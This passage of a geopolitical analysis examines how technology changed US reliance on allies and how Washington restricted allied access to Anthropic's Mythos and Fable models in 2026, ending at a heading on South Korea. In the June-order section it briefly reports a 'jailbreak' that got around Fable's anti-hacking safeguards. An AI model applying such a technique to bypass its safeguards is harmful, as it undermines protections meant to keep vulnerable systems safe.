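Several technologies then removed most of this need within about six years. A new version of the B-52 could fly roughly 10,000 miles without refuelling, compared with 6,000 for earlier versions, and jet tankers extended its range further. Intercontinental missiles could reach Soviet targets from silos in Montana, and submarines could fire missiles from the sea. The command changed quickly, according to Hopkins's year-end figures.

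| December | Overseas bases | B-47 bombers | B-52 bombers | Intercontinental ballistic missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 25 | 1,366 | 488 | 6 |
| 1963 | 10 | 613 | 636 | 631 |
| 1965 | 7 | 114 | 600 | 880 |
| 1966 | 3 | 0 | 591 | 968 |

Two of the last three bases were on American territory, in Guam and Puerto Rico, and the third was in Canada. But the table counts only bases that the command ran itself. In April 1966 it transferred its three Spanish bases to another part of the US Air Force and stayed at one as a tenant. The fall from 25 to 3 therefore overstates how many foreign bases the United States gave up.

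The United States did give up its bases in Morocco. The last B-47s there stood down in July 1963, under a 1959 agreement to leave by the end of that year. *Time* gave two reasons for the deal: the newly independent country wanted all foreign forces out, and Washington expected the airfields to lose their strategic value soon. *Operation Reflex* lists a balance-of-payments problem among the reasons for ending the overseas alert, along with a RAND finding that Soviet light bombers could hit the forward bases. Better technology made withdrawal possible, but it was only part of the reason for it.

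Washington also withdrew missiles from allied countries. Before its intercontinental missiles were ready, it had placed 60 medium-range Thors in Britain, 30 Jupiters in Italy and 15 in Turkey. It had removed all of them by the end of 1963. President Kennedy had secretly promised Moscow that he would remove the Jupiters from Turkey as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis. Turkish leaders disliked losing the missiles because they saw them as proof of American commitment. In April 1963 an American missile submarine visited Izmir, partly to reassure them.

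Britain, Italy and Turkey stayed in NATO, and the American promise to defend them did not change. Spain, which had no American defence treaty, renewed its bases agreement in 1963. Morocco had no such treaty either, so its case is little evidence of whether an alliance can survive the loss of its bases.

The substitutes still required some foreign bases. Early submarine-launched missiles could fly only about 1,400 miles, so the Navy kept submarines at Holy Loch in Scotland from 1961 and at Rota in Spain from 1964. The submarines left Rota in 1979, partly because Spain insisted. They stayed at Holy Loch until 1992, by which time the Soviet Union had collapsed and newer missiles had several times the range.

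The United States also found new uses for old bases. On 18 June 1965, less than three months after the overseas alert ended, 27 B-52s flew from Guam to bomb targets in South Vietnam. Tankers on Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American rule, soon began refuelling such missions. The nuclear bombers left Fairford in 1964 and Morón in 1965, but sixty years later American planners wanted both bases for the bombing of Iran. Time's *U.S. Bases Abroad* had warned in the early 1960s that Portugal, angry that Washington did not support its colonial rule, might close the airfield in the Azores. The airfield stayed open, and aircraft on their way to Iran used it too.

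### Guided bombs and allied pilots

About 8% of the bombs the American-led coalition dropped on Iraq in 1991 were guided. The share rose to about a third in Yugoslavia in 1999 and more than half in Afghanistan in 2001. Guided bombs let one aircraft do work that had once taken many, and most allies fell behind.

The war over Kosovo showed Washington how awkward allied help could be. NATO then had 19 members, and several governments wanted to approve sensitive targets in advance. President Jacques Chirac of France later took credit for the bridges still standing in Belgrade. Michael Short, the American general who ran the air campaign, told the Senate that he would have struck the centre of Serbian power on the first night. The Americans kept stealth aircraft on a separate schedule that their allies did not see. These included B-2s that flew round trips of about 30 hours from Missouri.

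In the 1999 Kosovo air war, the allies mattered most for their airfields, especially those in Italy, where most of the aircraft were based. The United States could probably have managed without the French and Dutch pilots, though more slowly. In response to the gap between American and European military capabilities, EU leaders agreed in December 1999 to build a force of up to 60,000 soldiers that could act without the Americans.

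On 12 September 2001, NATO invoked Article 5, its promise of mutual defence, for the first time. The United States accepted little of the help it was offered. NATO shared intelligence, opened ports and airspace, and sent radar aircraft to patrol American skies, which freed American radar aircraft to go to Afghanistan. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said that the mission should determine the coalition, and the United States ran the war itself. Britain joined the first strikes and other allies sent special forces, but under American command.

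The Taliban government fell within about two months of the American invasion in 2001, with only a few hundred Americans on the ground at first. Afghan militias did most of the ground fighting, so the United States relied on local soldiers instead of allied ones. It also needed an airfield in Uzbekistan, which was not a treaty ally. Uzbekistan expelled the Americans in 2005, after Washington criticised its government for shooting protesters.

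Guided bombs helped remove the Taliban government but could not police Afghanistan afterwards, and in less than two years the United States again needed NATO troops. By 2003 much of the American army was in Iraq, and NATO took command of the international force in Afghanistan that August. At its peak in 2011 that force had about 130,000 troops, roughly 40,000 of them not American. About 1,100 non-American coalition soldiers died in the war.

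This precedent applies less well to AI. Washington came back to its allies because it needed soldiers to hold territory, and robots that could patrol a town would remove that need.

### Shale and the Gulf

American crude oil production rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 12 million in 2019, mostly because of shale drilling. In 2020, for the first full year in at least seven decades, the country exported more petroleum than it imported. Its imports from the Persian Gulf fell from about 2.4 million barrels a day in 2008 to under 0.8 million in 2020.

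The United States remained committed to protecting the Gulf monarchies even as it imported less oil. In September 2019, an attack on the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq, which Washington blamed on Iran, briefly stopped about half of Saudi Arabia's oil production. President Trump wrote that the United States did not need Middle Eastern oil and gas, and he did not order a strike in response. The American commitment seemed to have weakened, but within weeks he was sending about 3,000 more troops to Saudi Arabia.

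America's formal promises to Gulf states have since become stronger. In 2023 Washington agreed to consult Bahrain on a joint response if anyone attacked Bahrain. In October 2025 Trump signed an order that treats an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to American security, and a defence agreement with Saudi Arabia followed in November. None of these is a treaty approved by the Senate, and a later president could drop them fairly easily. But the American garrisons were still in the region when the war with Iran began.

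The American commitment to the Gulf survived the shale boom because it had never rested mainly on American oil imports. President Roosevelt met the Saudi king in February 1945, when the United States still produced more than half of the world's oil. Oil has a world price, so a blockade of the Gulf would raise what American drivers pay wherever their petrol comes from. Japan and South Korea buy most of their oil from the Gulf. Washington also wanted to contain Iran and protect Israel.

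So it is risky to measure how much the United States needs a partner by what it buys from that partner. People who expect Arizona's chip plants to end American interest in Taiwan are judging need in much the same way. The comparison with Gulf oil is not exact, since new oil wells abroad can make up for lost Gulf output more easily than anyone can replace the most advanced chips.

### NATO without the Soviet Union

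The Soviet collapse reduced American dependence on allies more than any technology had, because it removed the threat that NATO existed to counter. The number of American troops in Europe fell from more than 300,000 in 1989 to about 100,000 by the mid-1990s. But NATO grew from 16 members in 1991 to 19 in 1999 and 26 in 2004. It also started fighting, first in Bosnia and then over Kosovo.

Byun (2024) describes an influential group of writers who argue that the United States can cheaply stop a rival from dominating Europe or Asia by leaving the job to regional allies. One of their best-known articles is "Come Home, America" (1997). The United States cut its forces but did not take this advice.

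Scholars disagree about why NATO survived. The political scientist Celeste Wallander argued that it had become a useful institution, with a joint command, shared procedures and years of practice in planning together, which were easier to adapt to new purposes than to build again. Another possible reason is that officials whose careers depend on an alliance seldom propose closing it. A review in The Strategy Bridge, a military journal, faults one study of alliances for saying too little about their bureaucracies, such as international and military secretariats.

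Habit alone may have kept the alliances going, since an alliance is likely to continue if nobody in government asks whether it is still worthwhile. Krepinevich found it odd that four major defence reviews in the 1990s paid so little attention to allies. The Clinton administration decided to keep about 100,000 troops in East Asia, roughly the Cold War level.

Others stress the influence that alliances gave the United States. European governments that relied on American protection had reason to defer to Washington. A Pentagon planning draft that leaked in 1992 proposed discouraging purely European security arrangements that might undermine NATO. In *Why NATO Endures*, Thies offers the more benign explanation that democracies quarrel but do not fear one another and want each other's approval, so their alliance tends to repair itself.

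The simplest explanation is that, with Russia weak, the United States could extend the guarantee at little apparent risk because it was unlikely to have to fight for Poland. This fits the 1990s best, but it does not explain why the United States sent about 20,000 more troops to Europe when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the promise became riskier again.

These explanations lead to different forecasts for a decisive AI lead. Joint commands would be less useful if American machines fought alone. Washington might spend less to keep its influence if allies had nobody else to turn to. The habit of working with allies could fade quickly under a president who dislikes alliances. The explanation that protecting allies carried little risk applies best to AI, because a country that no rival could resist would risk little by protecting others. The 1990s are also the closest precedent for such a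 lead, and the number of countries under American protection rose then.

### Why states break alliances

Few American alliances have broken down. President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan in order to recognise Beijing, and Washington suspended its obligations to New Zealand in 1986 after New Zealand refused entry to ships that might carry nuclear weapons. In neither case had a new technology made the ally useless. Political scientists have turned to other countries' treaties for a larger sample.

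In *Premature Alliance Termination* (2006), a manuscript published the next year as *Terminating Alliances*, Brett Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun sorted 304 alliances between pairs of states, formed between 1816 and 1989, by how they ended. A member broke 105 of them, and the members renegotiated the main obligations of 75. Another 47 ran to their agreed end, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence. The remaining 44 were either still in force at the end of 2001 or had been replaced by new pacts with the same obligations. The alliances that ended had lasted 9.3 years on average.

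They then estimated how various changes affected an alliance's yearly risk of ending early through violation or renegotiation. They measured a state's power by its share of the world total on six indicators, including military spending, energy use and population. They counted a change in power as significant if either member's share had risen or fallen by more than 10% since the alliance began.

| Change since the alliance began | Increase in the yearly risk of an early end |
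|---|---|
| Either member's power rises or falls by more than 10% | 88% |
| A member's political institutions change | 53% |
| The outside threat to a member falls by more than 30% | 62% |
| A member forms a new alliance with another state | 226% |

Leeds and Savun warn that the last figure is probably misleading, because some states look for new partners when they already want to leave old ones. The result for threat also loses statistical significance when they define a fall in threat differently.

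The 88% figure cannot show whether a leading power like the United States becomes more likely to leave its allies as it pulls further ahead, because the test combines rises and falls in power and counts changes in the weak partner as well as the strong one. The test would also capture a lead in AI only indirectly, through measures such as energy use and military budgets.

But they also found that alliances between a major and a minor power were 59% less likely to end in violation than alliances between equals. In the model for violations alone, a change in power multiplies the yearly risk by about 2.5, and being unequal multiplies it by about 0.4. These effects almost exactly cancel, so an unequal alliance whose members' power has shifted is about as likely to end in violation as an equal one whose members' power has not.

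America's alliances with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines are unequal, and both sides have been democracies for much or all of each alliance's history, which also lowered the risk of violation in the data. Linking military promises to other kinds of cooperation, such as trade, reduced violations by 62%. Close military coordination in peacetime, which the American alliances also have, roughly doubled the risk. Leeds and Savun had expected the opposite and could not explain the result.

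On the measure Leeds and Savun used, the American share of world power fell by about half between the early 1950s and 1990. Washington's Asian treaties have therefore carried the extra risk of ending that comes with such a shift for most of their existence, yet they are still in force after more than seventy years. *American Alliances and the Long Peace* puts the lifespan of the average alliance at about eleven years. American alliances are so unusual that averages from other alliances may be a poor guide to them. Leeds and Savun studied only pacts with two members, so their sample excludes NATO.

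Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, found that between 1919 and 2001, non-democracies were more likely to break two-country alliances early after a leader with a different base of support took power. Such changes had no effect in democracies. If that still holds, a new American president should threaten alliances less than allies fear, although few presidents in that period had campaigned against the alliances.

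*Holding Hands While Parting Ways* examines renegotiation in two-country alliances from 1945 to 2001. It treats a dissatisfied member as a danger to the alliance unless the partners find new terms, and argues that this is easier when each can show commitment and they can see which solutions would work. If AI made an ally less useful, the partners could therefore usually consider new terms as well as keeping the old ones or ending the alliance. According to *The art of uncommitment*, leaving by an agreed procedure is a common way for alliances to end in peacetime. The United States could lawfully leave its alliances with Japan and South Korea, since both treaties allow either side to withdraw with a year's notice.

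### Losing several uses at once

Each earlier change removed only part of what an ally offered. When Turkey lost its Jupiter missiles, it still had a large army, a border with the Soviet Union, and a radar at Diyarbakır that had been tracking Soviet missile tests since the 1950s. AI could replace soldiers, analysts and factory workers at around the same time, which would leave an ally with much less to offer.

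Suppose, in invented units, that an ally provides four benefits worth 3 each and costs 6 to protect. If technology replaces one benefit, the alliance still has a net value of 9 − 6 = 3. If it replaces three, the net value is 3 − 6 = −3, unless protection also becomes cheaper. An alliance that could survive the loss of any one benefit might therefore not survive the loss of three.

Still, past losses were less isolated than this suggests. Within forty years, Britain stopped hosting Thors and bomber alerts, the Soviet threat disappeared, and American pilots no longer needed British ones. The alliance survived, but the allies had decades to find other purposes for it. AI might allow only a few years, and that speed is probably the better reason to doubt that the precedents apply.

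The argument is weakest when an ally's contribution depends on its location. The Philippine Senate voted in 1991 to end the American lease on the naval base at Subic Bay, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, and the Americans left the next year. The 1951 defence treaty stayed in force. In 2014 the two governments agreed to let American forces use Philippine bases again, and in 2023 they added four sites, three of them in northern Luzon, facing Taiwan. The location, which had lost its value when the main rival was far away, became valuable again when China became the rival.

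Technology that replaced one foreign site often created a need for another. From 1957, American U-2 spy planes flew from Peshawar, in Pakistan, over the Soviet missile test site at Tyuratam, according to *Bases Abroad*. The flights stopped in 1960, after the Soviets shot one down, and satellites took over the work. Pakistan lost its role, but the satellites needed ground stations abroad, such as Pine Gap.

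## How Washington handled allied access to its best models in 2026

Satellites and long-range bombers changed what the United States needed from its allies, but frontier AI also gives those allies a new reason to depend on the United States. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to withhold it from them for the first time. American models were only months ahead of Chinese ones, so the year is an early and imperfect test of how Washington would behave with a decisive lead.

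### The order of 12 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. It shared Mythos with selected technology and security companies and American government agencies so they could repair their systems first. By mid-June it had given access to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in healthcare, power and water, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026).

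The EU had a harder time, negotiating for weeks before Anthropic offered it access in early June, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. The offer was for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Soon afterwards Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but has safeguards against hacking that Anthropic partly removed from Mythos.

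On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, whether abroad or in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

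Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence where a product might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

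The department was probably stretching both powers. It had never before treated an AI model as controlled technology. It had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely, without giving them the code, was not an export. A bill now before Congress would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors think it doesn't already have that power. A rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence is also an odd basis for a licence requirement that covers every Canadian. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

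The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. It said the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it also complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

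### Eighteen days without access

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, three days after the order. They discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the summit, also raised the matter with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The leaders promised closer coordination on AI but were still working out the scheme when the summit ended.

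On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. All the partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos again, while the French government could not.

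Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Mythos remained available only to the approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed adding foreign ones.

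### Anger in Europe, and a signature

European politicians responded mostly by calling for AI of their own. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug the infrastructure they control. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called AI capability the central question for national defence. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes these politicians and several others, none of whom proposed withholding European chipmaking machines in return.

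The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in late June, while the controls were still in force. They had presumably decided to join earlier, and the initiative commits its members to little, but they could have delayed signing until ENISA regained access. Forethought's proposed trade of chips for model access requires allies to make one conditional on the other, and here they gave Washington a diplomatic success without asking for the model in return.

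The European Commission responded more quietly to the loss of Mythos. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Axios that the Commission looked forward to more talks with Anthropic and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. He also said European legislation was not up for negotiation, so the Commission wasn't offering looser rules in exchange for access.

More than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter against the restrictions within a week, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The paper recommends a transatlantic working group to settle such disputes in advance. It argues that export controls on frontier AI can't work without the countries that hold key parts of the chip supply chain.

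### Americans first, again

OpenAI was also about to release a new model, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners, the first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 8 July the administration cleared a general release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that an executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models, but argues that no company would treat such a request as voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic.

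In August the administration finished its framework for testing new models but did not publish it. It also ran a programme that gave trusted partners early access. Even companies trying to join were unsure of the rules, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. Foreign governments had no published rule to rely on either.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. Anthropic had already held back its new Mythos 5.1, offering it only to American organisations. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who explained the request by saying "Because they're American companies" and called this the policy for every new frontier model. Britain's institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards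 before its release in June, so any American head start that time must have been short.

Within three weeks, the White House reversed its decision to block British testing, according to Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security*. But the British institute still cannot legally force companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Two days after news of the reversal, Britain and Canada announced that they would share more information on frontier AI and explore testing models together.

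In mid-October it was still unclear whether the American framework allowed companies to share models with foreign governments, one of several gaps listed in Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Commerce Department issued a new export rule in November, but it restricts sales of AI chips to data centres in certain countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), so it would not have helped ENISA or the British institute.

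### Indifference, a security scare or sales

President Trump told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot". Lutnick's order made no distinction between Britain and China, perhaps because a government that feels so far ahead treats allies as outsiders. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was astonished that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar the British from American models.

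Anton Leicht thinks officials didn't consider the allies. He thinks they were worried about hacking at home and chose export controls because those were the quickest tool. If he's right, allies will wait for each powerful new model whether or not anyone has found a flaw in it, and the wait will get longer if the American lead grows. The limits on Mythos 5.1 fit this prediction well.

People who see the restrictions as a short security scare can point out that Americans lost access too. The Fable shutdown is weak evidence for this view, because the order didn't apply to Americans, who lost the model only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners. GPT-5.6 is better evidence, since most Americans also had to wait for it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers suspected the June order only continued the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic,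 but the treatment of GPT-5.6 makes that less likely.

If security was the only reason for the restrictions, those on the next model should depend on how well it can hack and should end once its maker has improved the safeguards. Americans and allies should also wait about equally long. The September request does not fit this explanation, because Britain's institute exists to find the kind of flaw that caused the June scare. The official said American systems had to be secure before anyone else got the models, which is a security reason but still puts allies second.

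Commercial interest may have ended the June restrictions. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of millions of people were using Fable, and the company was preparing to go public. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (2026) argues that the order also undermined the administration's programme to promote exports of American AI. If commercial interest was the reason, popular models will return abroad within weeks, and specialised ones with few foreign customers will stay restricted for longer.

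Fable and Mythos followed that pattern, but Fable has stronger safeguards, so a government concerned only with security would also have released it first. A clearer test would be whether Washington let a very profitable model go abroad despite a flaw its maker could not fix. If it did, it would have put sales ahead of security.

The security scare probably explains why Washington acted in June, and indifference to allies explains why it chose such a blunt measure. By September, serving Americans first looked more like a habit. With a lead of months, Washington could put allies second but could not keep them out for long.

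A decisive lead would remove some of the pressure to restore allies' access after a cut-off. The German Marshall Fund reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable does, so foreign customers who lost Fable could switch to one of those. If there were no comparable Chinese model, American companies would lose sales only while the cut-off lasted.

### What an allied model would cost

If allies can't count on American models, they could build their own. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026), written days after the June order, estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, which is roughly the sum of its separate figures.

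| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, with data centres | 275–300 |
| Spending to keep voters on side, such as cheaper electricity | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power until the data centres are ready | 25 |
| Energy and power grids | 13 |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

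Leicht warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be far off, but he thinks their order of magnitude is right. He assumes that the project would copy the methods American companies already use, because no other method has produced a frontier model. The project would have few customers at first, so it would need fewer chips to serve them than an American company does, but perhaps more for research. He expects about 3,000 technical staff to cost $40 billion over the four years, or $3.3 million a year each, because the project could not offer them shares that might rise sharply in value. Many would have to come from American companies and would bring their knowledge with them.

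At $125 billion a year, the project would cost about a fifth of what Canada and NATO's European members spent on defence in 2025. The European Commission has already proposed a package with a similar total, €422 billion ($490 billion). But that money would be spread over ten years and would cover chips, cloud computing and software as well as AI, and the Commission has not settled who will pay.

Leicht thinks the realistic founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they rely on American security guarantees. Washington could also offer individual members data centres or exemptions from export controls if they left. He would therefore have members commit most of their money irrevocably.

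The harder obstacle is that Nvidia is American, so Washington could refuse to let it sell the 3 million chips. In that case, Leicht proposes that the coalition withhold the machines and materials that American chip production needs. He expects Nvidia to lobby on the coalition's side, since it would lose both supplies and sales.

This threat is weaker than it looks. Losing South Korea's memory chips would hurt most quickly, but South Korea would probably not be a member. A Dutch embargo on chipmaking machines would work too slowly, since the project would need Nvidia's chips in its first months. But Nvidia plans its production years ahead, so the prospect of losing the machines might worry it immediately.

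The project would also depend on American coding agents until it had good ones of its own, and Anthropic already limits how its best models can be used to develop rival ones. Leicht thinks the project could release a frontier model within about two years if things went well. It would then still need customers, and governments might have to push their own companies to buy from it.

In a summary of an interview with Leicht, Reed reports that Leicht expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, it has already reached about $600 billion and would be double the original estimate by the end of 2028.

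Leicht does not expect any government to attempt it. He also rejects the cheaper option of building a model that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if Washington restricts access to frontier models, a second-rate model won't protect anyone, and if it doesn't, allies should buy American models. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises the essay but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing.

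So far, allied access has fallen somewhere between Leicht's two cases. Allies could buy nearly every American model, with interruptions, and they still had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 during the one in June. A European model slightly behind the frontier would have added little to that. It would add much more if Washington cut off all American models at once, as it might in a serious dispute with Europe.

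Britain went through something similar with nuclear weapons. In 1946 Congress barred the government from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 the United States agreed to cooperate again. Having its own weapons made Britain a more useful partner, so an ally that built its own AI model might regain access even if that model never overtook the American ones. But Washington also relented because the Soviet Union had caught up in some areas and had just launched the first satellite. If the United States had a decisive lead in AI, no rival would be close enough to put that kind of pressure on it.

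### Using the models instead of building them

Four months before the June order, Leicht and Ball (2026) gave the opposite advice in *The Race Worth Winning*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country that used American models well in its hospitals and factories could benefit from them without paying to develop its own.

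The June order is the obvious objection to adoption, since a country that relies on a model for more of its work is hurt more by losing access. Leicht still thinks adoption is the better choice, combined with agreements that secure access and make American companies depend on foreign partners.

A rough calculation supports him for the economy as a whole. If the best models add 2% to the yearly output of the EU, Canada and Australia, compared with the next best they could get, losing the best models for 18 days every year would cost them about 0.1% of output. Leicht's project would cost them about 0.5% a year. Cut-offs would have to total about three months a year before the project paid for itself, ignoring any revenue it earned and the extra damage from sudden interruptions.

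The calculation fails for cyber defence, because a few weeks' delay can be enough for attackers to find flaws before a security team does, whereas a hospital that writes its letters with a slightly older model for 18 days hardly notices. An ally could rely on American models for most of its economy and still want a guaranteed supply, or a capable model of its own, for cyber defence. Guaranteed early access would be much cheaper than building a frontier model, but the G7's trusted-partner scheme would have had to offer it in writing.

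## What follows for Japan and South Korea

Leicht doubts that Japan or South Korea would reliably join an allied AI project, because both depend on American protection. Their access to American models and other benefits from Washington will therefore depend mostly on what they can offer in return. Japan's most valuable asset is its location. South Korea has a large army and factories that the AI industry badly needs.

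### What Japan offers

Japan's islands stretch for almost 2,000 miles, from Hokkaido, near Russia, to Yonaguni, about 70 miles from Taiwan. Warships from China's northern and eastern ports have to sail between these islands, or around Taiwan, to reach the open Pacific. That is the main reason the United States keeps more troops in Japan than in any other foreign country.

Yokosuka, near Tokyo, is the home port of the only American aircraft carrier based abroad. Carriers based in the United States spend long periods in repair and training, and the voyage from San Diego to Yokosuka takes about ten days at 20 knots. By a common rule of thumb, the Navy needs at least three carriers based at home to keep one in a distant region. Replacing Yokosuka would therefore take about two extra carriers, which cost roughly $13 billion each without aircraft.

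Japan pays about 211 billion yen ($1.3 billion) a year towards the cost of American forces, under an agreement that expires in March 2027. Japanese companies dominate the markets for several materials and machines used in chipmaking. Japan's armed forces have about 220,000 people, half as many as South Korea's, although Japan's population is more than twice as large.

AI could replace some of these contributions. A much richer America would have little need for $1.3 billion a year. Uncrewed ships have no sailors to rotate home, so the Navy could keep one on station with fewer in reserve, though they would still need fuel, ammunition and repairs. American companies could eventually learn to make Japan's chip materials. But Japan contributes few soldiers, so its value as an ally would fall little if soldiers became less useful. Machines could make it a stronger ally by offsetting its coming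 shortage of people of military age.

Even with a decisive lead in AI, the United States would benefit from Yonaguni's location. A LUCAS drone flying from the Japanese island at 55 knots would reach Taiwan in just over an hour, soon enough to hit an invasion fleet in the middle of the strait.

Tokyo's permission is also hard to replace. In notes exchanged alongside the 1960 treaty, Washington agreed to consult Japan before launching combat operations from Japanese territory, except to defend Japan. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April 2026, Senator Roger Wicker asked whether the Pentagon could realistically expect allies to let it use their bases without conditions. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, thought it sensible to seek assurances in advance, but he expected each government to decide for itself when war came, because it answers to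 its own people. He added that host countries already prevent some live-fire training for domestic reasons.

### Japan's defence plans

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government is revising Japan's three main security documents and aims to finish by the end of 2026. The new strategy will centre on "denial", meaning that an invader should expect heavy losses, according to *Japan to Feature Denial Capabilities in Security Documents* (2026).

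In September, Japan Today's *Japan mulls 52,000 unmanned systems target in 5-year defense buildup* (2026) described a preliminary draft of the spending programme. Japan would acquire about 52,000 uncrewed systems in five years, including 10,000 long-range drones to attack land targets and 1,300 to attack ships. AI and uncrewed systems would cost about 7 trillion yen, six times as much as in the current plan. Another 10 trillion yen would prepare Japan for a long war, with enough ammunition, missiles and fuel to fight for a year. If Japan lost drones as fast as Ukraine did in 2023, all 52,000 would last about five months, although many of Japan's would be larger and Japan would be defending islands instead of a long land front.

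Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Japan to beef up its defense with drones, AI and missiles* that officials also hope uncrewed weapons will make up for falling troop numbers. Building them without foreign parts will be difficult because Chinese imports dominate Japan's commercial drone market.

Japan's defence budget is still in dispute. Takaichi's government is considering up to 70 trillion yen (about $440 billion) for the five years from April 2027, compared with 43 trillion in the current plan, according to *Takaichi Administration Eyes 5-Year Defense Budget of 70 T. Yen* (2026). Some officials want to raise the total by including coast guard and economic security spending. The Finance Ministry proposed between 50 trillion and just under 60 trillion yen, which would be less than 2% of GDP, according to *Pentagon Official Calls for Higher Japan Defense Spending* (2026). The Trump administration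 wants its allies to spend 3.5%. If 60 trillion is about 2%, meeting the American target would take about 105 trillion, well above even the 70 trillion to 80 trillion that the defence ministry has requested.

Two parts of the plans would also make Japan less dependent on the United States. Under the draft, about 100 small satellites would find and track targets, which could reduce Japan's reliance on American targeting data for its long-range missiles. The defence ministry wants an "AI orchestrator", a platform that would combine several AI systems in military headquarters. Officials are considering American AI, Japanese AI or a mixture. If the platform could switch between systems, a cut-off like the one in June 2026 would do less damage.

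Japan is tying its technology industry more closely to America's. In October 2025 the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on cooperation in AI, quantum computing, fusion energy and other fields. Japan also promised to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs, and it was a founding member of Pax Silica. These agreements give Washington more reason to value Japan, but none guarantees Japan access to the best American models.

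### Japan's bargain as the lead grows

If the American lead were a matter of months, Japan's bargaining position would stay about the same. Washington would still need its bases in Japan to deter China and Japanese export controls to slow China's chipmaking. Tokyo could use both as leverage to ask for a written promise of early access to new American AI models.

If America led in AI by years, Washington would want more launch sites on Japan's southern islands and fewer soldiers living there. Okinawa has 0.6% of Japan's land but about 70% of the area in Japan reserved for American forces' exclusive use. Many Okinawans would welcome fewer Americans, so Tokyo could find it easier to host the bases. But a smaller garrison would also be a weaker tripwire, and launch sites would draw Chinese missiles. Washington would probably press for the right to use the sites without consulting Tokyo. Japan's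 right to be consulted would then be one of the most valuable things it had to trade, and Tokyo would be unwise to give it up for anything Washington could easily take back.

Under a decisive American lead, Japan's position would depend on whether China could still threaten American cities with nuclear weapons. If it could, Japan's islands would help show that Washington was serious about defending the region. If it could not, the islands would lose most of their military purpose, and Japan would have to rely on trade and on whatever its companies could still make better than American robots could.

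### What South Korea offers

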